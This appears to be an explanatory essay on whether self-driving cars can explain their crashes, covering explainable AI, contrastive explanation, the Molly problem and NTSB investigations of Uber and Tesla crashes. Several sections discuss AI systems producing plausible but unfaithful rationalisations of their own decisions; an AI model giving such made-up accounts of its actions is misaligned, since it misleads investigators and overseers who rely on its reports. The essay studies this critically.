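# Asking a self-driving car why it crashed: what a useful machine explanation needs, and whether it can be believed

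## The crash, the question and how a self-driving car decides

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human. When a human driver crashes, police officers, insurers and sometimes a court ask the driver what happened, and even a self-serving answer usually gives them somewhere to start. When a car with nobody in it crashes, there is no driver to ask. Since about 2015, engineers, lawyers and standards bodies have been trying to work out what could replace the driver's account. Their work is part of explainable AI, a wider field whose researchers look for ways to show people why trained software produced a particular result.

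A thought experiment shows most of the difficulty in getting a self-driving car to explain a crash. An empty car leaves a clear road in daylight and drives into a wall, and nobody sees it happen. Investigators find the car's computer intact and ask it why it crashed. If the computer can answer, it might give any of these four answers.

It could print the internal numbers of its neural network, the trained software that interpreted the camera images and chose the path. For one decision these could run to many millions of values. The printout would be accurate, since the car calculated its path into the wall from those numbers, but nobody could read it. Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, a computer scientist and a lawyer at Harvard, wrote in The Royal Gazette's *How do we hold AI accountable?*, just after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018, that a raw record of the car's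 "thinking" would probably be meaningless to a human. Even in a much smaller printout, the one important line can be hard to find. In October 2020, a driverless race car steered into a concrete wall because its steering signal had become an invalid value. Stumpf reported in *Here’s Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (2020) that this value was on the team's monitors among some 1,500 others, while every warning flag stayed green.

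Or the computer could report that the steering wheel turned four degrees to the right. This is true and short, and it helps investigators check the steering gear, which was working if the software commanded four degrees and the wheels moved four degrees. Otherwise it gives them only what they could have got from the tyre marks.

They hope for an answer like "I took the pale wall for open road". They can act on a mistake like that by looking for other pale walls on the car's routes and testing the same software in front of them. But the answer leaves out a lot, such as whether the cause was the paint, the low sun or too few walls in the training data.

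Finally, the computer could produce a fluent sentence that a person or a text-generating program made up to fit the event: "I steered right to avoid a pedestrian who had stepped off the kerb." There was no pedestrian, but no witness could contradict it. An invented explanation could also match the true one word for word. A text generator that knew only that the car had hit a pale wall could easily guess "I took the pale wall for open road", so investigators could not tell from the wording whether the sentence described how the car decided or was made up afterwards.

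### Where the question comes from

In June 2015, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, considered how a self-driving car's decision might be defended in court. Fortune (2015) reported that he thought a defence based on averages would fail. If the defence argued that the decision was right in 999 cases out of 1,000, the opposing lawyer would reply that the court is trying this case. Khen Elimelech, whose research King's College London described in 2026, similarly objects that failure statistics give the odds of another failure but cannot explain why a particular car made a particular error.

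In *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars*, posted on Robohub on 12 April 2016, Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, imagined a driverless car killing a teenage girl on a bicycle and described two possible investigations. In the first, the police have to call in the manufacturer, which weeks later blames an "unexpected situation", pays compensation and withholds the technical details as intellectual property. In the second, an independent driverless car accident investigation branch, with a status like that of air accident investigators, opens logs in a standard format, finds the fault in the AI within days and orders a recall. Winfield was worried about access, and in his story the right people find the reason once they have the data and the tools to read it.

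Three months later Will Knight raised the possibility that they would not. His article, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, followed two accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. One was a fatal collision with a truck in Florida. In the other, a car hit the barriers on both sides of a Pennsylvania highway and overturned. When a trained system misrecognises an object, Knight wrote, it can be hard, though not impossible, to know which feature of the image led to the error. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, told him that a car run entirely by one trained network would be difficult to interrogate because its output is "a fairly inscrutable function". Knight later made the point more sharply in a passage that MacDailyNews reprinted in *The Dark Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), writing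 that if such a car one day crashed into a tree, "you can't ask it" why. The Florida investigation supported his concern. In September 2017 a staff member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, said the data had let investigators establish that the car did not detect the truck, but not why.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Gerald Sussman and Lalana Kagal ran a project that aimed to let people ask a car why it crashed. Their project page, *The Car Can Explain!*, lists police officials, insurance companies and the people harmed among those who will want answers after an accident. Their method started with the log of the CAN bus, the car's internal network, over which the brakes, wheels and engine exchange messages. One program cleaned the log, marked events such as the moment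 when the operator braked, and worked out how they overlapped in time. A second program then explained a chosen event, such as a skid, using models of the car's parts and of the forces on its wheels. Leilani Gilpin, a doctoral student on the project, described the result in a 2018 talk, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, as a coherent story of what happened and why. She had to work largely with simulated logs because no one would release data from real accidents.

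The approach suits brakes and tyres because their physics is well established. No comparable theory exists for the networks that recognise objects, so for those Gilpin used a more modest method, a monitor around the network that checks whether its output is reasonable. The monitor can flag an absurd answer but does not explain why the network gave it.

The closest thing to an official version of the thought experiment is the "Molly problem", which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set out in *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021). A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. What should happen next? The Autonomous Drivers Alliance, a campaigning body, and researchers in Munich devised the problem as an alternative to the trolley problem,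 the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. They also surveyed the public. ITU's *Self-driving cars* (2020) reports that 73 per cent of the first 300 respondents would keep such vehicles off the road if they could not recall the details of the crash, including the speed, when the software identified the risk, and whether it had detected Molly as a human. Only 12 per cent would let them drive regardless. The survey circulated ahead of a UN event on AI, so the respondents were probably already interested in the subject. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU group, was still asking the question in March 2023, on slides for a symposium on connected cars (Balcombe, 2023): "How can the AD Software explain what happened?"

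The example of a self-driving car hitting a wall had appeared in the research literature by January 2022 at the latest. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) used it throughout *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car sped up, hit an unseen bump and was thrown off the road into a nearby wall. They argued that when an explanation leaves out a cause, listeners fill it in themselves, and may do so wrongly. Someone told only that the software "saw 50" may well blame the sign rather than the debris.

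### From camera to steering wheel

To know where to look for a reason, one has to know how the car decides. Engineers have traditionally divided the job into four stages. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the surroundings, such as a van 30 metres ahead, a kerb to the right and a cyclist beyond it. Prediction estimates where the moving things will be over the next few seconds. Planning, done by a part of the system called the planner, chooses the car's own path and outputs it as a trajectory, a list of positions at future times. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats several times a second.

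Each stage passes the next an output that a person can inspect, which is a great help after a crash. If the wall is missing from the list of objects, perception failed. If the wall is on the list but the planned trajectory runs through it, the planner failed. Prediction should hardly matter for a wall, unless the software classified it as the back of a slow lorry and expected it to move off. If the trajectory safely avoids the wall but the car doesn't follow it, control failed. This happened to the race car in 2020, when its intended path was fine but its steering had locked.

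An end-to-end system replaces the handovers with one trained network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands or a trajectory. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia had already demonstrated such a car when Knight wrote his 2016 article. The network does not need a list of objects, so an investigator may have no list to check for a missing "wall" entry. Some pattern among the network's internal numbers may well correspond to walls, but no engineer put it there or named it.

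Real systems often fall between the two designs. The planners that MIT AeroAstro described in September 2026 take in camera and lidar data, form a high-level summary of the surroundings, decide what the car should do next and output a trajectory, all inside trained networks. A newer family, the driving vision-language-action models, produces text alongside the trajectory. The older four-stage design still has the problem, because its perception stage is usually a trained network too. Investigators can use the handovers between stages to identify which one failed, but in the Florida crash they got no further than that.

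### Why a trained network holds no readable rule

A programmer who wants a car to stop for walls could write a line of code that brakes if an upright surface lies across the path within 40 metres. After a crash, an investigator could find that line and see that the distance should have been 60 metres.

A neural network has no such line. It consists of a very large number of small sums. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. The weights start out random. During training the network receives recorded scenes, and a program compares its output with what a good driver did, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the difference smaller. After millions of these adjustments the output is usually close to good driving. No step in this procedure records or requires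 a reason. Whatever the network has learned about walls is spread across weights that it also uses for lorries, bridges and bright sky.

Sean Welsh wrote in The Conversation in April 2017, after a crash involving an Uber test car, that what "decided" not to slow down at a blocked junction would be a complex state of a network, not a line of code telling the car to slow when it cannot see. Other kinds of software are easier to follow. In a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, one can trace any result back step by step. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) makes this comparison with the accident investigator in mind.

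The same paper also covers a partial remedy called rule extraction, in which researchers approximate a trained network with symbolic rules and then put the rules into words. Some decisions do not fit any rule accurately, and some rules are too complicated to help. This is a particular problem for crash investigators, because the approximation is least likely to be accurate when the network behaves unusually, as when a car drives into a wall on a clear day.

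### Faithful, plausible, rationalised

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. Security researchers at McAfee put a sticker on a 35 mph speed sign, and a Tesla's driver-assistance system read it as 85 and accelerated. For that event, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests the explanation "Speed limit shows 85 mph, accelerating". This explanation is faithful if the car accelerated because it read the sign as 85. Removing the sticker and seeing whether the car still accelerates would test that.

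An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. During tests of an experimental planner on a closed course, a car behaved unexpectedly near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. According to *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), the planner's output instead pointed to a stopped vehicle that was not there. The wrong explanation seemed more natural, even to an experienced driver sitting in the car.

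A rationalisation is a reason composed to fit an action, without access to what caused it. For example, a program that has learned from thousands of human-written captions how people explain braking might receive a video of a braking car and output "the car slowed for the pedestrian at the crossing". This may be right, because cars often brake for pedestrians at crossings, but the program would have output the same sentence if the car had braked for a shadow.

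People are unreliable reporters of their own decisions. In *Why Did the AI Cross The Road* (2018), Technology and Society argued that a machine built to give reasons as people do will therefore make up stories, and that its makers may have "just taught the AI to lie". On that view the whole effort is doomed. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, writing a month earlier, were more hopeful. A program can keep an exact record of its inputs, unlike a driver relying on memory, so with the right design it might explain itself better than a person would. The two positions are closer than they seem because they concern different kinds of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kortz mean one that software works out from the record of the decision, while the pessimists mean one that software makes up afterwards to satisfy the person asking. Each system has to be tested to find out which kind it gives.

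An answer from the crashed car therefore needs to be both useful and faithful. It is useful if it helps the person asking to repair the software, recall other cars or settle who is liable. It is faithful if the reason it gives caused the car to act as it did.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it leaves the listener with a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. In their view, faithfulness helps but isn't necessary, and an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable by humans is probably out of reach. People accept one another's accounts on similar terms. This standard seems reasonable for everyday use. It can also expose errors where observations are plentiful, since a false explanation of a car that drives the same streets daily will sooner or later be contradicted. A single crash without witnesses offers few chances to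 catch a false explanation. A car can also make the same movements for very different reasons. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) turns the questioning of a car into a formal method. In its central collision, the software registered another car as signalling a right turn and drove on. A careful program could have done that, and so could a reckless one, or one that looked for chances to crash. An investigator who stops at the first account that fits the wreck cannot tell which of these three kinds of program the rest of the fleet is still running.

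## What an answer must contain to be useful

Even a faithful answer can be useless. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton imagined a car owner who asks why the car is belching thick black smoke, hoping to fix it. The owner gets a complete explanation, from which it follows that the smoke had to occur. This may not help much, because many causes of the smoke also cause the engine to run normally, and removing one of them might stop the car from starting. Lipton thought the owner would do better with an explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

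### Why this rather than that

Many why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if the "rather than" is unspoken. The thing that didn't happen is called the foil, and a different foil can call for a different answer. In one of Lipton's examples, a farmer in India blames a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it came to India rather than to other countries.

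Lipton borrowed from John Stuart Mill's account of the controlled experiment to find the cause that answers a given question. He said an explanation should cite a cause in the history of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones fell ill. If both had it, syphilis still caused Smith's illness but does not explain the difference. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, in which the explanation cites a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. He explained his going to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton objected that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited him too, and in that case it would not explain his choice.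 Similarly, the pale paint explains why a car hit this wall rather than the one before it only if the earlier wall was not pale.

Naming a foil also makes the question answerable. People who ask why something happened often want to know what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't, and Lipton pointed out that this question is usually too vague to answer. If the car hadn't hit the wall, it might have been going more slowly, or nobody might have built the wall. If investigators use yesterday's uneventful trip down the same road as the foil, they hold fixed everything the two trips share, including similarities nobody has noticed. The only remaining difference might be the height of the sun, but there might also be a wet road and a new software version, and Lipton left open what to do when there are several differences.

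*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of foil, both of which matter after a crash. The foil can be something that never happened ("why did the car hit the wall rather than brake in time?") or another real event ("why did this car hit the wall when the one before it drove past?"). A fleet operator is well placed to answer questions of the second kind, because many cars with the same software pass the same spot.

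Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of more than 250 social science publications, found that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a great many, and their biases affect the choice. They also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause, which fits Peter Norvig's worry that a court would not care about the other 999 decisions. *Explainable AI* (2017) presents Lipton's work as encouraging, because an explainer who knows the difference between two cases can answer the question without knowing every cause.

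Miller's review concerns everyday explanation, though. In a crash inquiry, whoever picks the one or two causes to report can pick those that suit the manufacturer. A short answer is still the right place to start, provided that the person asking can find out about the causes it left out.

### The wall in numbers

Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s², a hard emergency stop on a dry road. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.8 metres. If the software first recognises the wall 12 metres away, the car hits it at about 18 km/h even under full braking. If the software recognises the wall 40 metres away, gentle braking of 2.4 m/s² is enough to stop in time.

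These figures assume that the brakes work immediately. If half a second passes between recognition and braking, the car covers another 6.9 metres and hits the wall at about 40 km/h instead of 18. So an answer that gives the recognition distance but omits the delay could mislead an investigator badly.

The useful question about this crash is why the software recognised the wall at 12 metres rather than at 40. The car did brake, so "why didn't it brake?" has no answer. "Why did it hit the wall rather than stop?" has too many true answers. The car would have stopped within 12 metres if its brakes had been capable of a little over 8 m/s², or if it had been travelling at 46 km/h with the brakes it had. An inquiry that went no further could blame the brakes or the speed for what was really a failure to recognise a wall in plain view. The car drove for two seconds between 40 metres and 12 metres,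 and a driver who had noticed the wall at 40 metres could have stopped without hurry.

### Who is asking

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who need explanations into end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. It notes that a lay person may be content with a simple account, while a developer wants the technical detail. After a crash, people differ just as much in what they want to do with the answer.

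The engineer wants to reproduce the fault. "Perception error" is too vague for that, whereas "pale paint in low sun" describes a scene that an engineer can build and test. The engineer also needs to know which part of the software went wrong, and the data passed between separate stages can help show this. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that separate stages also have a drawback, because errors pass from one to the next and build up.

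An accident investigator needs the order of events, with times, and a way to rule out other explanations. The investigator treats the car's answer as a lead to check, so it is of little use without the evidence behind it.

A court deals with one decision and wants to know whether a particular fact made a difference to it. Mason Kortz, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, says a helpful explanation might show how much weight an input carried, whether the system would have decided differently if one factor had changed, or why it treated two similar-looking cases differently. The last is Lipton's kind of question. The facts alone do not settle who is to blame.

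The regulator is responsible for all the other cars, so it has to find out whether the software fails at only one wall or at every pale wall. ITU's 2021 report adds that it is hard to tell whether the traffic rules for automated vehicles need to change without understanding why a collision happened. It recommends standardised data on near collisions as well as crashes, and predicts that some companies will resist sharing it for commercial reasons.

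Someone injured by the car doesn't clearly fit any of the groups that Omeiza and colleagues describe, which include pedestrians and cyclists, but as people who signal their intentions to the car. An injured person wants to know whether the car detected them, what it did next and whether help is on the way, and later needs enough information to dispute the company's account. *Contrastive Explanation* cites Sandra Wachter and colleagues' argument that contrastive explanations let people understand and contest a decision without the company opening up its software. That is more convincing for a refused loan than for a crash, because a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the decision can reapply when they earn more, while an injured pedestrian can't change the outcome.

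A passenger has to decide whether to stay in the car, and companies have an interest in the passenger staying. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a test ride in an Uber self-driving car with a "pacifier" screen for anxious passengers, which showed the road with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. Upol Ehsan, the researcher who took the ride, found that the screen made the scene look stranger.

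### What people ask when the car can answer

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected passengers' questions directly. They showed 17 licensed drivers six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen. Two were uneventful, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The videos came from a study of human drivers, but the participants believed the car was driving itself. A member of the research team posed as the car and typed replies from experts' notes on each video, or said they didn't know if the notes had no answer.

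The 17 people asked more than 300 questions. The largest group, 23.9 per cent, was about repairing trust after something had gone wrong. These included whether anyone was hurt and whether the car could have avoided the crash. Another 23.3 per cent were about what such cars can do and how they work. Questions aimed at diagnosing the event and questions challenging the car's decisions made up 18.5 per cent each, and the remaining 15.5 per cent were about the car's surroundings and condition.

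Participants rarely asked "why not?" or "what if?" outright, but they may still have wanted contrasts, because the alternative they had in mind often came out later. After one near-crash, a participant asked why the car had gone into the centre lane and learned that it was avoiding the vehicle behind. Only the fifth question revealed that this person was thinking of the right-hand lane, where another car was approaching. Participants asked an average of three or four follow-ups for each main question, so a system that gives only one answer will often have answered the wrong question.

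In a second study, 83 new participants watched six near-crashes and crashes and then took a quiz on what had happened. One group got no explanation, a second read a written account of each event, a third could question a language model that had the experts' notes, and a fourth could do both.

| What participants received | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.7 |
| Questions and answers | 58.3 |
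| Written account | 65.1 |
| Written account, then questions and answers | 65.1 |

Being able to ask questions did not measurably help on its own, even though the model answered about 95 per cent of questions about the events correctly. This is probably because people don't know what to ask. In the group without the written account, only 42 per cent of questions were about the event. The rest were mostly general questions about automated vehicles, which the model answered correctly only 60.6 per cent of the time, or 48.2 per cent in the group that had both the written account and the chance to ask questions. After a crash, it therefore makes sense to volunteer a full account before taking questions. The model was GPT-3, and a current one would probably do better on the general questions.

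The study measured whether explanations help people understand an event. It could not measure whether a car can produce them, because human analysts had written the reasons about human drivers. In one reply, the "car" blamed a near-crash on its attention being on communication, which makes sense for a driver on the phone but not for a self-driving car. A participant in the first study had reasonably questioned a similar reply, asking why server communication took priority over what was happening outside the car.

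### Molly's questions

In the Molly problem, an unoccupied car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it. The problem comes with a much longer list of questions. Bryn Balcombe told Swissinfo that he and his colleagues created it to focus people on what information is important. They deliberately left out how the collision happened so that respondents would think of the many ways it could have. Balcombe (2022) later presented the results question by question.

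Most of the questions concern the time before impact. Of the respondents, 93 per cent expected the software to be able to recall when it identified the risk of a collision. For recalling whether it detected Molly, the figure was 96 per cent, and it was the same for when. For recalling whether it detected her as a human, the figure was 91 per cent, and for when, 90 per cent. Between 96 and 98 per cent wanted to know whether the car took action to avoid her, when, and what it did.

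In a collision, 99 per cent expected the car to record the time and place, and 98 per cent expected it to record its speed. Afterwards, 97 per cent expected the car to be aware that it had hit someone, and the same share expected it to warn other road users. Stopping at the scene and alerting the emergency services were each expected by 94 per cent. After a near miss, 88 per cent wanted the same details recorded, which is harder because the car must first detect that something nearly happened.

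A related study, summarised by ITU in 2021, looked only at behaviour after a collision. People thought that automated cars would stop, call the police and record the scene, apparently unaware that there might be no rule requiring this. They would pay for the equipment, but less than the strength of their preference suggested, and ITU took this as a sign that the market might not provide it without regulation.

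The survey asked what, when and whether questions, but no why questions. Balcombe groups the answers under four broader questions: whether the software understood the situation, whether it understood the hazards, whether it took the correct action, and whether the outcome met the duty not to endanger others. The car in the wall crash could meet every expectation in the survey, reporting the time, the place, an impact at 18 km/h, recognition at 12 metres and full braking, and investigators still wouldn't know why recognition came so late. They would at least know to ask about the late recognition, which they couldn't have learned from the tyre marks.

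A case somewhat like Molly's occurred on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, during pick-up time. The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* judged that a human driver would probably have hit the child as well. That compares the robotaxi with a typical driver, but a parent might prefer to compare it with a car that slows to walking pace outside a school when lessons end.

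### A full answer

For the wall crash, a good system could open with the sentence "The car hit the wall at 18 km/h because the software classified the wall as open road until the car was 12 metres away." It would keep the rest of the explanation available, with a record for each part. The details below are invented to fit the distances worked out above.

| Part of the answer | What it contains | Record that proves it |
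|---|---|---|
| What the sensors registered | The camera images show the wall from 70 metres away. The lidar registered a flat surface there from 60 metres. | Raw camera and lidar recordings |
| What the software took it for | "Open road" until 12 metres, then "solid obstacle". It gave the camera more weight than the lidar. | Perception output for every cycle, with times |
| Which options it weighed | At 50 metres, staying on the main road or taking a right-hand fork on the route; it chose the fork, mistaking the wall for its entrance. At 12 metres, swerving left or braking; it chose braking because the swerve would not have cleared the wall. | The planner's candidate paths and their scores |
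| What the car did | The steering wheel turned four degrees right at 50 metres. Full braking began at 12 metres. | Steering, brake and wheel-speed logs |
| What would have changed the choice | With the wall darkened, the same software recognises it at 41 metres and the car stops. With the sun higher, it does so at 38 metres. Removing the shadow at the kerb changes nothing. | Replays of the recording, with the software version |
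| What is unknown | Why training left this weakness, which other walls would trigger it, and whether dirt on the lens contributed. | None yet; a list of the tests still to run |

The first four parts can come from the car's records, if it stored enough. What would have changed the choice can only be found by running the software again, because it concerns events that never took place. This is also the only part that tests whether the opening sentence is true. Without it, the "because" in that sentence is based only on the order of events, and the wall's colour is only a suspected cause.

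An answer should include the unknowns, even though manufacturers may be tempted to leave them out. People soon fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, as Jacovi and colleagues warned with their example of a misread speed sign. If the answer did not mention the lens, an insurer could reasonably assume that someone had ruled it out.

The injured person may want only the opening sentence and what the car did, while the engineer will go straight to the replays. Not every car could supply the data for the table, because an end-to-end network may have no label like "open road" or list of scored options to store.

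### Convincing without helping

Asking readers whether they found such an answer convincing is a poor way to find out whether it works. Kaur, Nori and colleagues showed why in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study of people who build machine-learning models for a living. They gave 11 Microsoft employees a table of 1994 US census data, a model that used it to predict who earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers had set six problems for them to find, based on interviews with data scientists. For one, they replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age.

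The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This lowered people's confidence in the model but made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds thought it was ready, and few voiced any suspicion. For any given chart, at most 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what its scores meant. Listeners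 can also supply rationalisations themselves. Harmanpreet Kaur told MIT Technology Review that it was particularly surprising to see people invent stories to justify oddities in the data.

Crash investigators have weeks instead of the hour these participants had, and they already know that something went wrong, which should help. In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, so practice may reduce some of the gullibility. But few investigators will know as much about trained software as the participants did, and extra detail will not necessarily protect them. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, one of Kaur's co-authors, found in 2018 that showing non-experts a model's workings could make its mistakes harder for them to detect.

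The doctored charts suggest a better test for crash explanations. Researchers could give half of the investigators the true account of the wall crash and the other half a false one that blames the shadow at the kerb. Both groups would then predict whether the same software would stop for a dark wall at noon. If they predict equally well, the true account has not helped, even if the investigators liked it.

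## What crash records show and where they stop

In the wall crash, almost every part of the full answer had a record to prove it. Real cars vary greatly in what they keep. A crash record, in the widest sense, is everything stored about the event: sensor data, detections, plans, commands, the software version and any messages to remote staff. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has used such records several times. It investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. US law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages, so a court that wants the same facts must get them another way.

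### Tempe: a new label and a blank history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data that Uber supplied, including a playback of what the sensors had registered.

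The software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal based on its label and from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and started again.

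| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all the later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch, otherwise along the next lane |
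| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away and kept detecting her until it hit her. Each time the software changed her label, however, it treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. When it kept a label long enough to track her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her. If the software had predicted her path correctly then, braking at about 4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop, would have stopped the car in time.

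At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

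Even if the system had skipped the one-second delay and braked as hard as its limits allowed, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. Braking could build up by only 5 m/s² per second, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force and had 1.2. The figures therefore don't support naming the delay as the reason she died. The lost tracking history explains much better why the car hit her rather than stopping.

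Uber later removed the delay, raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and added mid-block crossing to the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. It then simulated the crash with the newer software, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This result fits the explanation, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation could not separate their effects.

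The records also corrected two misleading accounts from the operator. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that, moments before the crash, she was attending to the tablet displaying the driving system's status. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. The streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip, and the camera inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in about the last three minutes.

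The other misleading account was the video from the car's front camera, in which the woman appears only about two seconds before impact, as if out of the dark. Four days later police recreated the scene at the same hour, and an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar clothes, holding a bicycle, from 194 metres away. At night a camera may record much less than a person can see.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, with Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. The statement of probable cause does not mention the labels. Leaving them out is defensible if the comparison is with an attentive operator, who would probably have had time to react. But an engineer at another company who wanted to know whether its software had the same flaw would learn much more from the timeline.

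### Mountain View: no exact reason

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X was travelling along a motorway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot assisting the driver, who remained responsible for the car. The motorway ahead divided around a paved triangle, marked off by painted lines, that ended in a concrete barrier. According to the NTSB, the car was about 170 metres from the barrier, 5.9 seconds before impact, when the system turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left and headed into the triangle. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car in front, so the cruise control began accelerating from 62 mph towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not activate because both were designed to detect vehicles.

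The timing data are as good as in Tempe, but the explanation is weaker. Investigators considered several possible reasons why the system steered left. The line on the right-hand side of the triangle was worn and faded, and the sun was shining towards the forward camera from six degrees to the left of the car's heading. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, or had found a stronger line on the left, or both. The NTSB wrote that "an exact reason is not known" and attributed the movement to limitations of the vision software. That finding doesn't tell an engineer on which roads the system might make the same error.

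The driver's earlier trips offered a good comparison for asking why the car crashed this time and not before. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the median again at the same junction. Investigators checked 15 days of logs from the previous month, looking only at his morning drives to work. They found two similar movements to the left, on 27 February and 19 March, and he had corrected each within two seconds. The logs held no location data, so investigators inferred from his routine that both had happened near the junction.

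He drove the same car along the same road at about the same hour on all these mornings, and the steering went wrong on only some of them. With the camera images from every trip, investigators could have looked for what differed on the bad mornings, such as the sun, the traffic ahead or a software update. Tesla changed its vision software after the crash, but the NTSB could not tell whether the new version would have kept the car in the lane.

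### Texas: two cars and two first accounts

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and went through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had the self-driving software on, so early coverage, such as Condon (2026), described the car as using an automated driving feature when it crashed. Tesla's head of AI disputed this, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

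The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph street when it crashed. WTOP, in *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026), took this to mean that the software was probably not at fault.

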